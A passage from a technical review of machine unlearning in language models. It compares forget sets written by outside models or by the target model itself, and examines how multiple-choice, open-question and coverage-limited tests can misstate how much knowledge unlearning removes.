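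Zhu and colleagues conclude that synthetic text can sometimes work better than the copyrighted original, and the Llama3 results support this for the questions they asked. But they present the task as removing copyrighted content, and copyright protects the wording. They did not test whether the models could still continue a passage from the novels. Unlearning with a forget set that contains none of Rowling's sentences might suppress the answer to "Who is Harry's godfather?" but leave the model able to reproduce whole paragraphs.

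### Does a more varied proxy work better?

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the three-step process helps by making the text more varied. To test this, they removed the steps one at a time and measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the others. A lower score means more variety. The utilities are averages over both models and all three methods.

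| Subject and process | Self-BLEU | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, full process | 0.758 | 17.83 |
| Biology, no bullet points | 0.880 | 13.50 |
| Biology, no bullet points or audiences | 0.899 | 12.71 |
| Biology, chapters only | 0.930 | 14.17 |
| Cybersecurity, full process | 0.811 | 17.33 |
| Cybersecurity, no bullet points | 0.880 | 17.38 |
| Cybersecurity, no bullet points or audiences | 0.903 | 17.80 |
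| Cybersecurity, chapters only | 0.930 | 16.93 |
| Harry Potter, full process | 0.778 | 28.05 |
| Harry Potter, chapters only | 0.913 | 21.67 |

Every step made the text more varied, and the full process had the highest utility for biology and Harry Potter. The differences in cybersecurity are too small to mean much. The Harry Potter averages include the faulty rows described above.

The biology average obscures differences between unlearning methods. Under RMU, the simplest textbook worked better than the full one on both models, lowering accuracy to 0.251 instead of 0.309 in Mistral and to 0.409 instead of 0.492 in Llama3. The full process worked better under RR and ELM, but about three quarters of its total advantage over the simplest one comes from Llama3 under RR. These results therefore give a developer who plans to use RMU little reason to add the extra steps.

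The experiment also cannot show whether the higher utility comes from variety or coverage. The list of ten subdomains stops GPT-4o-mini from repeating itself, but it also makes the model cover parts of the subject that it might otherwise have skipped.

### What a proxy can reach and what it can't certify

The economics textbooks and the generated Harry Potter textbooks are fairly good evidence that a proxy corpus can suppress a subject. The developer doesn't have to know which texts the model learned the subject from, or have access to any of them. The corpora in these experiments vary a great deal in how much else they damage, so anyone building a new one has to test abilities that seem unrelated to the subject, including arithmetic.

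But the generator must have learned about the subject. GPT-4o-mini was trained on plenty of text about wizards and viruses, and it could write chapters on meltwater beneath the Greenland ice sheet. It can't write a text that states where Marta Ellinghaus grew up, though, which is the fact she wants removed, unless it happens to have learned it. Even for a well-known subject, Xu and colleagues object that text from an outside model may not match what the target model has learned and can miss implicit knowledge, so they have the target model write its own.

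Unlearning with a proxy gives much weaker evidence that a particular document's influence is gone. Xu and colleagues define the ideal forget set as the relevant training texts plus every text with the same meaning. With a proxy, nobody has identified those training texts, so there is no specific model retrained without them to compare against. A score near 25% on glaciology questions would not show the magazine publisher whether the model can still recite the paragraph with the ferry horn. The publisher would need a passage continuation test on that paragraph. Multiple-choice scores also depend partly on the format.

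Even the removal of a subject may be less complete than the scores suggest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answers from the activations of models unlearned with RMU, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But when they unlearned Mistral-7B with CUT and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP cybersecurity performance recovered. They describe this text as the retain corpus, which covers topics such as databases and web development, but call it the forget set in the caption of the results. The model could have relearned attack techniques from the forget set, whereas recovery after training on the retain corpus would mean that most of the knowledge had never been removed.

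## Can the model supply its own forget set?

A developer without the training data could prompt the target model for information about a person or subject and use the answers as the forget set. An outside model may not have learned where Marta Ellinghaus grew up, but the target model has, which is why she is complaining. The risk is that the target model's answers may omit information it has learned or include fabrications.

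### Passages written by the target model

RWKU gives the developer only a person's name and the target model, with no retain set. Jin and colleagues had each model write descriptions of a famous person, then unlearned those descriptions. For refusal tuning, the model wrote questions about the person instead of descriptions. For comparison, they ran gradient ascent (GA) on text from the person's Wikipedia page.

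GPT-4 wrote the test items from Wikipedia text, and the researchers kept only those that Llama 3 8B could answer. They also tested neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The scores below are ROUGE-L, averaged over 100 people removed one at a time, except for the trivia column, which comes from a general quiz.

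| Model and forget set | Blanks | Questions | Neighbouring blanks | Neighbouring questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85.9 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 53.5 |
| GA, Wikipedia text | 40.7 | 36.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 41.9 |
| GA, own passages | 39.1 | 31.6 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 52.5 |
| NPO, own passages | 33.4 | 21.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 41.2 |
| Refusals to own questions | 72.7 | 13.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 59.3 |
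| Phi-3 Mini, before | 47.1 | 47.4 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 15.1 |
| GA, Wikipedia text | 37.1 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 15.1 |
| GA, own passages | 17.8 | 14.3 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 15.4 |
| NPO, own passages | 22.5 | 16.9 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 15.3 |
| Refusals to own questions | 47.6 | 46.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

In Llama 3, GA on the model's own passages suppressed the target knowledge about as much as GA on Wikipedia text and did less damage to everything else. In Phi-3, it suppressed the target knowledge far more but did slightly more damage to neighbouring facts. Jin and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page covers more of the target but also contains a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's own text is closer to the information stored in the model. The two kinds of text also differ in style and probably in length, so this is only one possible explanation.

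Gradient ascent on the model's own passages affected Llama 3's predictions of existing text about each person much less than gradient ascent on Wikipedia text did. The prediction loss on that existing text started at 227 and rose to 1,641 with Wikipedia text, but only to 259 with the model's own passages. A self-written forget set might therefore stop the model from answering questions about Ellinghaus but leave it able to predict the magazine profile almost as well as before.

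Refusal tuning cut Llama 3's score on questions by 63 points but its score on fill-in-the-blank items by only 13. It also made the model refuse many questions about neighbouring facts. On Phi-3, it had almost no effect. Both the examples and the loss differ from the gradient ascent runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using questions instead of passages.

### Incomplete requests and unlearned facts

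Ellinghaus can't see which facts about her the model has learned, so she might leave out her school or list a sister who never appeared in the training data. Kim and colleagues built a version of TOFU to test both mistakes.

The researchers chose 20 invented authors and took 15 question-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama 2 7B on ten of each author's pairs and withheld the other five. The deletion request included only five of the ten pairs the model had learned about each author. They also trained the model on all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to retain.

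They then ran plain GA, with no retain loss, on two forget sets. The first contained the 100 requested pairs that the model had learned, and the second also included the 100 pairs it had never seen. Each cell gives the answer probability and then ROUGE-L after 60 steps, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts tested | Before | Known facts only | Known and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.312 / 0.424 | 0.292 / 0.402 |
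| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 / 0.986 | 0.624 / 0.631 | 0.382 / 0.609 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 / 0.991 | 0.658 / 0.640 | 0.412 / 0.609 |
| Real authors | 0.058 / 0.886 | 0.063 / 0.776 | 0.004 / 0.750 |

The facts left out of the request faded at almost the same rate as facts about unrelated authors. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the effect on unrelated authors at each step, almost no loss remained. Forgetting five facts about a person therefore had little specific effect on the other five, which faded because of general damage to the model. Wu and colleagues had instead found that gradient ascent removed facts it was meant to keep, but their model had learned those facts together in one paragraph, whereas TOFU's question-answer pairs are separate training examples.

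Adding the never-learned facts lowered the probability of retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412. Both runs had 60 steps, so the larger set didn't get more updates, and each known pair in it appeared about half as often. Greater forgetting of the requested facts doesn't explain the drop either. After 48 steps, the run with the larger set had lowered the probability of the requested facts only to 0.350, but that of the retained facts was already down to 0.435.

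But the experiment does not control for the size of the set, for example with a run that adds 100 pairs the model did know. The damage also looks much smaller in the model's generated answers, where ROUGE-L on the retained facts was 0.640 in one run and 0.609 in the other. The never-learned facts clearly made the model less confident in its correct answers but had little effect on how much of those answers it produced.

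By the inner-product rule, the harm depends on how much the gradients for the never-learned facts overlap with those for the retained facts. Kim and colleagues measured a much larger overlap for never-learned facts than for known ones. They reason that the model has no stored memory of an unknown answer to remove, so the update changes parameters that the model uses more widely. The size of the update probably matters too, because gradient ascent makes its largest updates on improbable words, which make up most of the details in an unfamiliar answer.

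### Making the model confess

The remedy proposed by Kim and colleagues, called CONFS, tries to list what the model knows without any access to its training data. For Ellinghaus it would work like this:

1. **Elicitation.** The target model receives only her name and an instruction to recall everything about her. It does this five times, with some randomness, so that different facts can come up.
2. **Triplets.** GPT-4o splits each claim into units of subject, relation and object, such as "Ellinghaus, home town, Esbjerg". If an object contains several facts, GPT-4o splits it again.
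3. **Repeated probing.** Some objects have details of their own. If the model has named a book by Ellinghaus, it is asked when the book came out. An answer of "unknown" ends that line of questioning.
4. **Questions.** GPT-4o turns each unit into a question with one short answer, or into two questions if the previous step added a detail.
5. **Consistency check.** The target model answers each question five more times. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original, and a pair stays only if the average is below 0.7.

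The check tests whether the model's answers are consistent, so if the model always says that Ellinghaus grew up in Aalborg, that claim goes into the forget set even if it is false. Kim and colleagues intend this, since a user would still see the claim. The threshold is also fairly lenient, because a pair can pass even if three of the five new answers contradict it.

They compared the resulting sets with the 400 training pairs that covered 20 TOFU authors. They counted a training pair as recovered only if a single generated pair stated the same fact.

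| Forget set | Pairs | True pairs recovered | Generated pairs that match a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without repeated probing or check | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS with repeated probing | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS with probing and consistency check | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The consistency check removed 457 of the 757 pairs without reducing the number of true pairs recovered, but the final set still misses 62% of the true pairs. Some of these misses come from strict scoring, because a true answer that gives a full name and a birthplace gets no credit if CONFS splits it into two questions. In more than half of the misses, at least part of the answer was in the set. In the rest, the answer was missing entirely, and the experiment above suggests that unlearning won't extend to facts outside the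 set.

Replacing GPT-4o with a small open model barely changed the quality of the forget set. This matters for privacy because a developer using GPT-4o would send all the target model's information about Ellinghaus to another company.

### Does a confessed forget set work better?

Kim and colleagues then used each set to unlearn the 20 authors. Each table cell gives the answer probability for the forgotten authors, followed by the probability for the retained authors. Both were 0.99 before unlearning.

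| Forget set | GA | GA, retain training | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.303 / 0.331 | 0.448 / 0.843 | 0.318 / 0.353 |
| Unstructured recall | 0.540 / 0.527 | 0.716 / 0.759 | 0.562 / 0.454 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 / 0.368 | 0.633 / 0.768 | 0.634 / 0.580 |
| CONFS | 0.372 / 0.621 | 0.521 / 0.781 | 0.443 / 0.681 |

CONFS did better than the other two generated sets under every method in the table. Under plain GA and NPO, it also preserved far more than the true pairs did. This is odd if a close match to the model's knowledge protects the rest, because the true pairs match that knowledge perfectly. CONFS has shorter answers and fewer pairs, and either could make unlearning gentler. If the researchers kept TOFU's usual five passes over the forget set, the model also received about 13 times as many updates with the RWKU-style set as with CONFS.

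Refusal tuning worked badly with every forget set. Even with the true pairs, ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to below 0.05, so the model had learned to refuse almost everything.

The RWKU-style questions in this test are often broad, such as a request to summarise an author's writing style, and differ from the descriptions that Jin and colleagues used for GA. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about passages.

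The advantage of CONFS almost disappeared on real people. Kim and colleagues removed ten famous people from Llama 2 7B, one at a time. With GA, the question score fell from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the RWKU-style set, and NPO gave 0.080 with both. Only refusal tuning showed a clear difference, leaving the score at 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with the RWKU-style set. These scores are averages over the ten people, and the paper reports no spread. Perhaps a model knows so much about very famous people that almost any questions about them target the right knowledge. If so, CONFS would help more with a lesser-known person such as Ellinghaus than with Donald Trump.

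### BiForget: a whole subject in the model's own words

CONFS suits people because facts about a person can be listed. Xu and colleagues' BiForget also covers whole subjects. The target model lists characters or concepts from the subject, then generates a few sentences about each in response to prompt templates from GPT-5. Generation stops when new text no longer adds much variety. A further stage uses adversarial prompts and a test for memorized text to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss.

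For Harry Potter, the researchers used the MUSE model, which had been fine-tuned on the novels. They compared three forget sets: the novels, the generated textbook from Zhu and colleagues, and text generated by the model itself. Forget set sizes are in chunks of 128 tokens. OBLIVIATE is the group's earlier unlearning method.

| Method and forget set | Chunks | Passages | Questions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
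| Retrained reference | – | 14.30 | 28.90 | 74.50 |
| GA, retain matching: novels | 8,401 | 11.19 | 10.12 | 11.98 |
| GA, retain matching: textbook | 20,806 | 11.76 | 15.26 | 9.23 |
| GA, retain matching: BiForget | 4,122 | 11.13 | 14.76 | 20.71 |
| NPO, retain matching: novels | 8,401 | 11.03 | 12.42 | 14.49 |
| NPO, retain matching: textbook | 20,806 | 11.92 | 12.49 | 9.33 |
| NPO, retain matching: BiForget | 4,122 | 11.37 | 12.75 | 20.77 |
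| OBLIVIATE: novels | 8,401 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| OBLIVIATE: textbook | 20,806 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 5.58 |
| OBLIVIATE: BiForget | 4,122 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.58 |

All three sets suppressed both the passages and the answers below the reference level. BiForget kept the most utility, but its score of 21 is far below the reference's 74.5. Lee and colleagues kept 44.6 with NPO and retain matching on the same novels, so these runs seem to have unlearned much more aggressively. GA and NPO without a retain term destroyed the model with all three sets.

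Larger forget sets also did more damage to utility under all three methods in the table. If each run made the same number of passes over its set, BiForget had about half as many updates as the novels and a fifth as many as the textbook. Needing less text is an advantage, but the result doesn't establish that the model's own wording protects utility.

For the hazardous subjects, Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and the same rival sets as Zhu and colleagues. The cells show percent accuracy under RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE, in that order.

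| Forget set | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Official WMDP | 28.4 / 32.2 / 32.1 | 26.3 / 27.1 / 25.7 | 59.1 / 61.6 / 61.7 |
| Textbook | 33.0 / 60.2 / 59.2 | 27.2 / 45.3 / 28.0 | 45.0 / 60.1 / 57.5 |
| Keyword | 70.4 / 65.5 / 62.5 | 38.2 / 46.3 / 30.6 | 62.1 / 59.3 / 61.0 |
| Filtered | 55.8 / 68.8 / 61.6 | 46.9 / 46.3 / 31.6 | 49.4 / 60.6 / 60.6 |
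| BiForget | 26.5 / 29.3 / 24.4 | 28.6 / 33.9 / 26.5 | 62.7 / 57.3 / 61.0 |

On biology, the model's own text suppressed more knowledge than the official papers did, although those papers include the sources of the test questions. On cybersecurity, the official set suppressed more under all three methods, by as much as seven points under ELM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which limits the quality of the text it can write. That is plausible, but weaker knowledge also leaves less to remove. Perhaps the model can recognise a correct option in a multiple-choice test but not produce the fact unprompted, in which case its own text would miss that knowledge.

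For individual facts, however, BiForget's target model only rewords statements that someone supplies. On TOFU, the researchers combined each original pair with its rewording, and forget quality rose for all five methods and all three sizes of forget set. With two authors to forget, GA went from 0.01 to 0.14, NPO from 0.27 to 0.33 and OBLIVIATE from 0.08 to 0.92, and utility changed by at most 0.02. With 20 authors, most gains were between 0.05 and 0.07, and several scores ended just above the 0.05 threshold. The combined set has twice as many examples, and the researchers report no run that repeats the originals instead.

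### Must the text come from the target model?

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the target model as the writer. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the real forget data and $q$ the distribution of the generated text, with average gradients $g_f$ and $g_q$. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

$$\|g_q - g_f\| \le L\,W_1(q, p_f)$$

$W_1$ is the distance between the two distributions, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one text to another. The closer the generated text is to the real data, the smaller the possible error in the update. They then assume that the target model's text is closer to the real data than another model's, because the target model trained on that data.

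That assumption is itself in question, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it, because a smaller upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Their experiment on this question compares the texts but not the results of unlearning on them. By their measure, the target model's text was closer to the subject of Harry Potter than text from Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-14B.

Zhu and colleagues compared unlearning results using textbooks written by the target model and by GPT-4o-mini. The target models were Mistral and Llama 3, and the unlearning method was representation rerouting. Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3's own biosecurity textbook worked less well than GPT-4o-mini's. So a small model can write a usable forget set, but the target model isn't always the best one to write it.

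### Textbooks and novels in two papers

Zhu and colleagues found that textbooks about Harry Potter made a better forget set than the novels, though some of their printed scores are unreliable. In the table from Xu and colleagues, the textbook has no clear advantage. It suppressed slightly less than the novels or about the same, and it kept less utility every time. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the subject:

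| | Textbooks did better (Zhu and colleagues) | No clear advantage (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Ordinary Mistral and Llama 3 | A model fine-tuned on the novels |
| Methods | RMU, rerouting, ELM | GA, NPO, OBLIVIATE |
| Test of forgetting | Multiple choice | Passage continuation, open questions |
| Test of utility | General knowledge, trivia, arithmetic | Questions about a Harry Potter fan wiki |

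The novels have an advantage as a forget set when the model has just memorized them, particularly if the test measures recall of their wording. An ordinary model has probably learned much of the plot from summaries, which resemble a textbook. The utility tests also favor the novels. A textbook about Hogwarts covers much the same material as a fan wiki, so unlearning it should hurt performance on questions about the wiki more than on arithmetic.

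The amount of training may also matter. Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of steps, and their RMU runs used only 50 or 100 steps of four examples each. Each run therefore used at most 400 of the 20,000 pieces of textbook, so the size of the set could hardly have affected the result.

The results of the two studies can conflict even when the model and method are the same. When Zhu and colleagues used ELM on Llama 3, the biology textbook lowered accuracy to 45.0% and the official papers only to 56.7%. Xu and colleagues say they followed the earlier settings, but they report 60.2% for the textbook and 32.2% for the official papers. If repeating an experiment can reverse the order of two forget sets, a difference of a few points between them is very weak evidence that one works better.

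### Why doesn't unfamiliar literature ruin the model?

The WMDP papers must contain many facts that a model with seven or eight billion parameters never learned. The TOFU experiment suggests that unlearning them should do a lot of damage, but RMU on these papers lowers MMLU by only a few points. The TOFU experiment used plain GA with no retain loss, so either RMU's retain loss or the method itself could explain the difference.

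The main TOFU results give some direct evidence of the retain loss's effect. The researchers counted 91% of the facts in the unstructured-recall set as outside the model's training pairs. Under plain GA, scores on the retained authors were 0.527 with that set and 0.621 with CONFS. Retain training raised them to 0.759 and 0.781. The retain loss closed most of the gap but also weakened the forgetting.

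A retain loss alone doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. In the cybersecurity runs by Zhu and colleagues, unlearning with the WMDP passages nearly eliminated Mistral's arithmetic ability under rerouting but not under RMU. Both runs used the same retain set, so the difference must come from the method and its settings.

RMU may be less sensitive to unfamiliar facts because its forget loss doesn't depend on the probability of the correct word, so a fact's low probability doesn't enlarge the update. NPO's bounded loss doesn't have the same effect. Without a retain term, NPO left the retained authors at 0.454 with unstructured recall and 0.681 with CONFS, a wider gap than under GA. Separating the two explanations would require running RMU on known and never-learned facts, with and without its retain term.

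The tests also make domain literature look safer than it does in the TOFU experiment. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, most of them far from virology, while the retained facts in TOFU concern other invented authors in the same format. RWKU shows how much the choice of test can matter. After GA on Wikipedia text with no retain loss, Llama 3's MMLU score barely moved, from 65.7 to 65.5, but its score on questions about neighbouring facts fell by 17 points.

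## Why can unlearning on documents fail a test made of questions?

After NPO with retain training on MUSE's news articles, the model could no longer continue the articles but had lost little of its ability to answer questions about them. Any of four causes could lie behind a result like this:

- Most of the loss fell on words that no question asks about, such as the ferry horn in the profile of Marta Ellinghaus.
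- A question about where Ellinghaus grew up leads the model to Esbjerg by a different route from the passage.
- The answer uses tokens that unlearning never suppressed. In a multiple-choice test, the model may only have to produce the letter A.
- The test covers too little of the text, or asks about facts that the retained texts also teach.

Several of these can occur together. They need different remedies, since a faulty test is no reason to change the forget set.

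### Words that no question asks about

Gradient ascent (GA) can make the magazine passage extremely improbable without making "Esbjerg" any less likely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar failure in TOFU. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The answer usually opens by repeating the birthplace and date, and unlearning strongly suppressed that opening. When the researchers supplied the opening, up to the word "is", the model completed the sentence with the correct name. The leakage score was about 0.9, higher than with the question alone at every stage of unlearning.

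The opening only repeats what the question already says, so it doesn't reveal the name. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence around the name. TOFU's forget set consists of question-answer pairs, so this problem isn't limited to documents, but it can be worse with them because any one question concerns a smaller share of their words.

### Another route to the same fact

Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models retrieved a fact from the text preceding it, not from the person's name. A model that has learned to do both might, after unlearning on documents, lose the link from the ferry horn to Esbjerg but keep the link from Ellinghaus's name to Esbjerg.

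A user can also work out a forgotten fact from other facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) unlearned 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. One was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of about 1.58. But the model still accepted that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. A separate language model could still infer the original fact from related facts like these.

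In most of the runs, counting these inferences lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20%. The separate model did the reasoning, so the result shows what a determined user could infer, not how the unlearned model would answer a direct question. Removing Ellinghaus's home town may therefore achieve little if the model can still output that she went to the school beside the Esbjerg ferry terminal.

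### Answers in tokens that unlearning never suppressed

Suppose a forget text states that Stephen King was born in 1947. GA lowers the probability of "1947" in text about King. But if a multiple-choice question lists 1947 as option A, the model only has to produce "A", and training on the forget text did not directly suppress that letter.

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to test for this. It covers the 200 famous people in RWKU, and the main results are averages over the first 100, unlearned one at a time. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to convert fill-in-the-blank items into multiple-choice questions about the same facts, and to rewrite open questions so that the tested model had to spell the answer one character at a time. A model normally produces a common word such as "author" as a single token, so to spell it out, the model must express the same knowledge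 in different tokens.

The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B averaged 46% on open questions about the target people, 77% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 71% on multiple choice and 42% on spelled-out answers. Besides GA, NPO and refusal tuning, the researchers ran direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

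The table shows the percentage by which each method cut those probabilities, first for the target people and then for retained facts. A negative number means the probability rose.

| Model, method and forget set | Open questions | Blanks | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GA on text | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| Llama 3, NPO on text | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
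| Llama 3, refusal tuning on pairs | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Llama 3, DPO on pairs | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Mistral, GA on text | 42 / 16 | 41 / 16 | 3 / 1 | 55 / 42 |
| Mistral, NPO on text | 53 / 27 | 55 / 32 | 4 / 1 | 80 / 72 |
| Mistral, refusal tuning on pairs | 33 / 13 | 24 / 35 | 11 / 12 | −3 / −7 |
| Mistral, DPO on pairs | 36 / 16 | 38 / 29 | 11 / 11 | 51 / 45 |

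On Llama 3, unlearning on text did carry over to open questions, where GA cut the probability of the right answer by 42%, to 26.5%. The cut was smaller where the answer needed new tokens, at 20% on multiple choice and 15% on spelled-out answers. Part of the multiple-choice gap arises because a model can guess the right letter. If the questions have four options, a model that knows nothing still gives that letter a probability of about 25%, so GA removed about 31% of Llama 3's lead over guessing, which is still less than the 42% on open questions.

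Refusal tuning reduced Llama 3's scores on open questions the most, by 58%, but it also reduced scores on questions about what the model was meant to retain by 48%. It had mostly taught the model to refuse questions, whoever they were about. Tests of general ability can miss this damage if they use multiple choice. Refusal tuning and DPO had little effect on scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, but scores fell significantly on TriviaQA, which asks open questions.

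The token explanation fits the Mistral results less well. GA cut spelled-out answers by 55%, more than open questions, although the answer tokens should have protected them. Ye and colleagues attribute this to general damage, since spelled-out answers about retained facts also fell by 42%. On multiple choice, refusal tuning on pairs cut the probability by 11% and GA on text by only 3%, which reverses the order of the two formats. But refusal tuning harmed retained facts slightly more than target facts, so its effect wasn't specific to the target facts.

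### What the benchmark can't separate

Ye and colleagues conclude that how well unlearning works depends heavily on the form of the training examples. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of form, because the loss always changes with it. They never ran GA or NPO on question-answer pairs, or refusal tuning on text. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Every method made five passes over its forget set, which involved far more tokens for passages than for short question-answer pairs. Any of these differences could explain why one method cut answers to open questions by 42% and another by 58%.

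Comparisons along a row are more reliable, because all four tests use the same unlearned model. But general damage lowers scores more on some tests than on others. GA on Llama 3 cut retained answers by 21% on blanks but by only 4% when spelled out. Paul and colleagues saw a similar difference in work on scientific claims, where retained knowledge suffered most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple choice. A small drop on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect the format's low sensitivity to damage, as well as an answer token that escaped suppression.

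As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose changing which concept the model recognises rather than what it outputs. Rank-one concept redirection edits a few early layers so that the name "Stephen King" produces the internal representation of another concept, such as Donald Trump. It needs no forget set or training and takes 21 seconds. On Llama 3, it cut answer probabilities by 71% on open questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 25% on multiple choice and 29% on spelled-out answers, and no retained score fell by more than 8%. However, the edited model makes false statements, such as that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal*. Redirection also affects everything the model has learned about a person, so it couldn't remove Ellinghaus's home town while keeping her research on meltwater.

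### When multiple choice and open answers disagree

There is more than one way to mark a multiple-choice test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared three ways on the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP:

- The right letter only has to be more probable than the other three.
- The right letter has to be the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary.
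- The model has to write out the correct answer itself.

The target model was Zephyr-7B, unlearned with either RMU or NPO. The researchers added a short optimised string to each question and recorded how often this produced the right answer, so the results measure recoverable knowledge rather than ordinary accuracy. The apparent effect of unlearning, especially with NPO, depended on how answers were scored. When the right letter only had to rank above the other three, both unlearned models looked much like the original. When it had to rank above the whole vocabulary, both looked thoroughly unlearned. When the models had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

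Such differences may arise partly from the answer format. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with plain biosecurity text as the forget set. Two of the methods, NPO and RMU, did about equally well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, lowering accuracy to 28% and 27%. The researchers then had the models answer in their own words and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

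NPO's score of 2% is low partly because the model could no longer write coherent text. Its printed answer to a question about virus genomes is "@nate" repeated over and over. NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to about the same level, whereas RMU had mainly changed their order. The model also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after NPO (46%) than after RMU (60%). A near-zero score on open questions is therefore hard to interpret without a matching test of whether the model can still answer other questions.

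These results also complicate the explanation that unlearning on documents fails because it leaves the answer tokens unsuppressed. On Llama 3, Ye and colleagues found that NPO on text cut the probability of the right letter by only 20%, while Fan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy almost to chance. Nothing obvious in Fan and colleagues' forget text would have made NPO suppress the answer letters either. Even when unlearning doesn't target the letters, accuracy seems to fall once it is strong enough to disrupt the model as a whole.

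Using a forget set in the same format as the test did not guarantee better results. For their refusal-style methods, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the plain text into question-answer pairs. With these methods, 7% to 38% of answers to open-ended questions still implied the correct answer, compared with 0% to 3% for GA, NPO and their variants, which were trained on the text. The methods also use different losses, so we can't draw a firm conclusion about the effect of format from this comparison. But the results do show that a model can score very low on questions after unlearning on plain text.

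Fan and colleagues warn that multiple choice can overstate forgetting, and their RMU result supports this. But on Ye and colleagues' benchmark, multiple choice usually showed less forgetting than open questions. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several formats, which at least shows where results differ by format.

### How much of the text do the questions cover?

MUSE uses 100 questions to test a model's knowledge of each corpus. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how much of the text those questions cover. They used an extraction model to turn the forget and retain texts into facts made of two entities and a relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School". They counted a fact from the forget set as covered if both its entities matched those in a MUSE question.

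They then removed from the test every fact that also appeared in the retain set with the same entities and relation, because a successfully unlearned model should still know these facts.

| Corpus | Facts in the forget set | Covered by MUSE | Facts left after removing shared ones | Covered by MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 193 (0.78%) | 16,912 | 102 (0.60%) |
| Books | 41,123 | 2,922 (7.11%) | 27,254 | 473 (1.74%) |

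The matching rule is loose, because a question about Harry and Ron can count as covering every extracted fact that links them. The extraction also made errors, and in a manual check of 100 chunks from each corpus, only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. Even if all the inaccurate facts were removed from the total and every covered fact were accurate, coverage of the novels would rise only from 7% to about 12%.

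A test with low coverage can still give a sound average score, just as pollsters don't have to interview everyone. But with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is enough to obscure many differences between methods. A small test also can't establish that a particular fact is gone.

MUSE's questions may also have been unrepresentative. Jiang and colleagues generated 69,609 new questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the novels. They counted a fact as remembered when the model's output contained every word of the reference answer. For the novels, GA with retain matching cut remembered answers from 25 to 6 (76%) on MUSE's own questions, but from 4,729 to 3,490 (26%) on the larger set. For news, the reductions were 45% on MUSE's questions and 21% on the larger set. Wider coverage made the same unlearned models look much less successful,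 although the new questions may also differ in kind because a different language model wrote them.

Jiang and colleagues also stress that they found up to a thousand times as many memorized facts as MUSE did, but this is mostly because they asked roughly 700 times as many questions about the news and 1,100 times as many about the novels. By the word-matching measure, the news model before unlearning had memorized 33% of MUSE's answers but under 7% of the new ones.

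Facts shared with the retain set distort the result in the other direction. Leaving them in raised the average ROUGE score on news by 20% to 26%. A higher score means that the model remembers more, so the overlap makes unlearning look less effective than it was, although Jiang and colleagues describe this as overestimating its effectiveness. The problem was worst for the novels, where 84% of the facts in MUSE's questions also appeared in the fan wiki that serves as the retain set.

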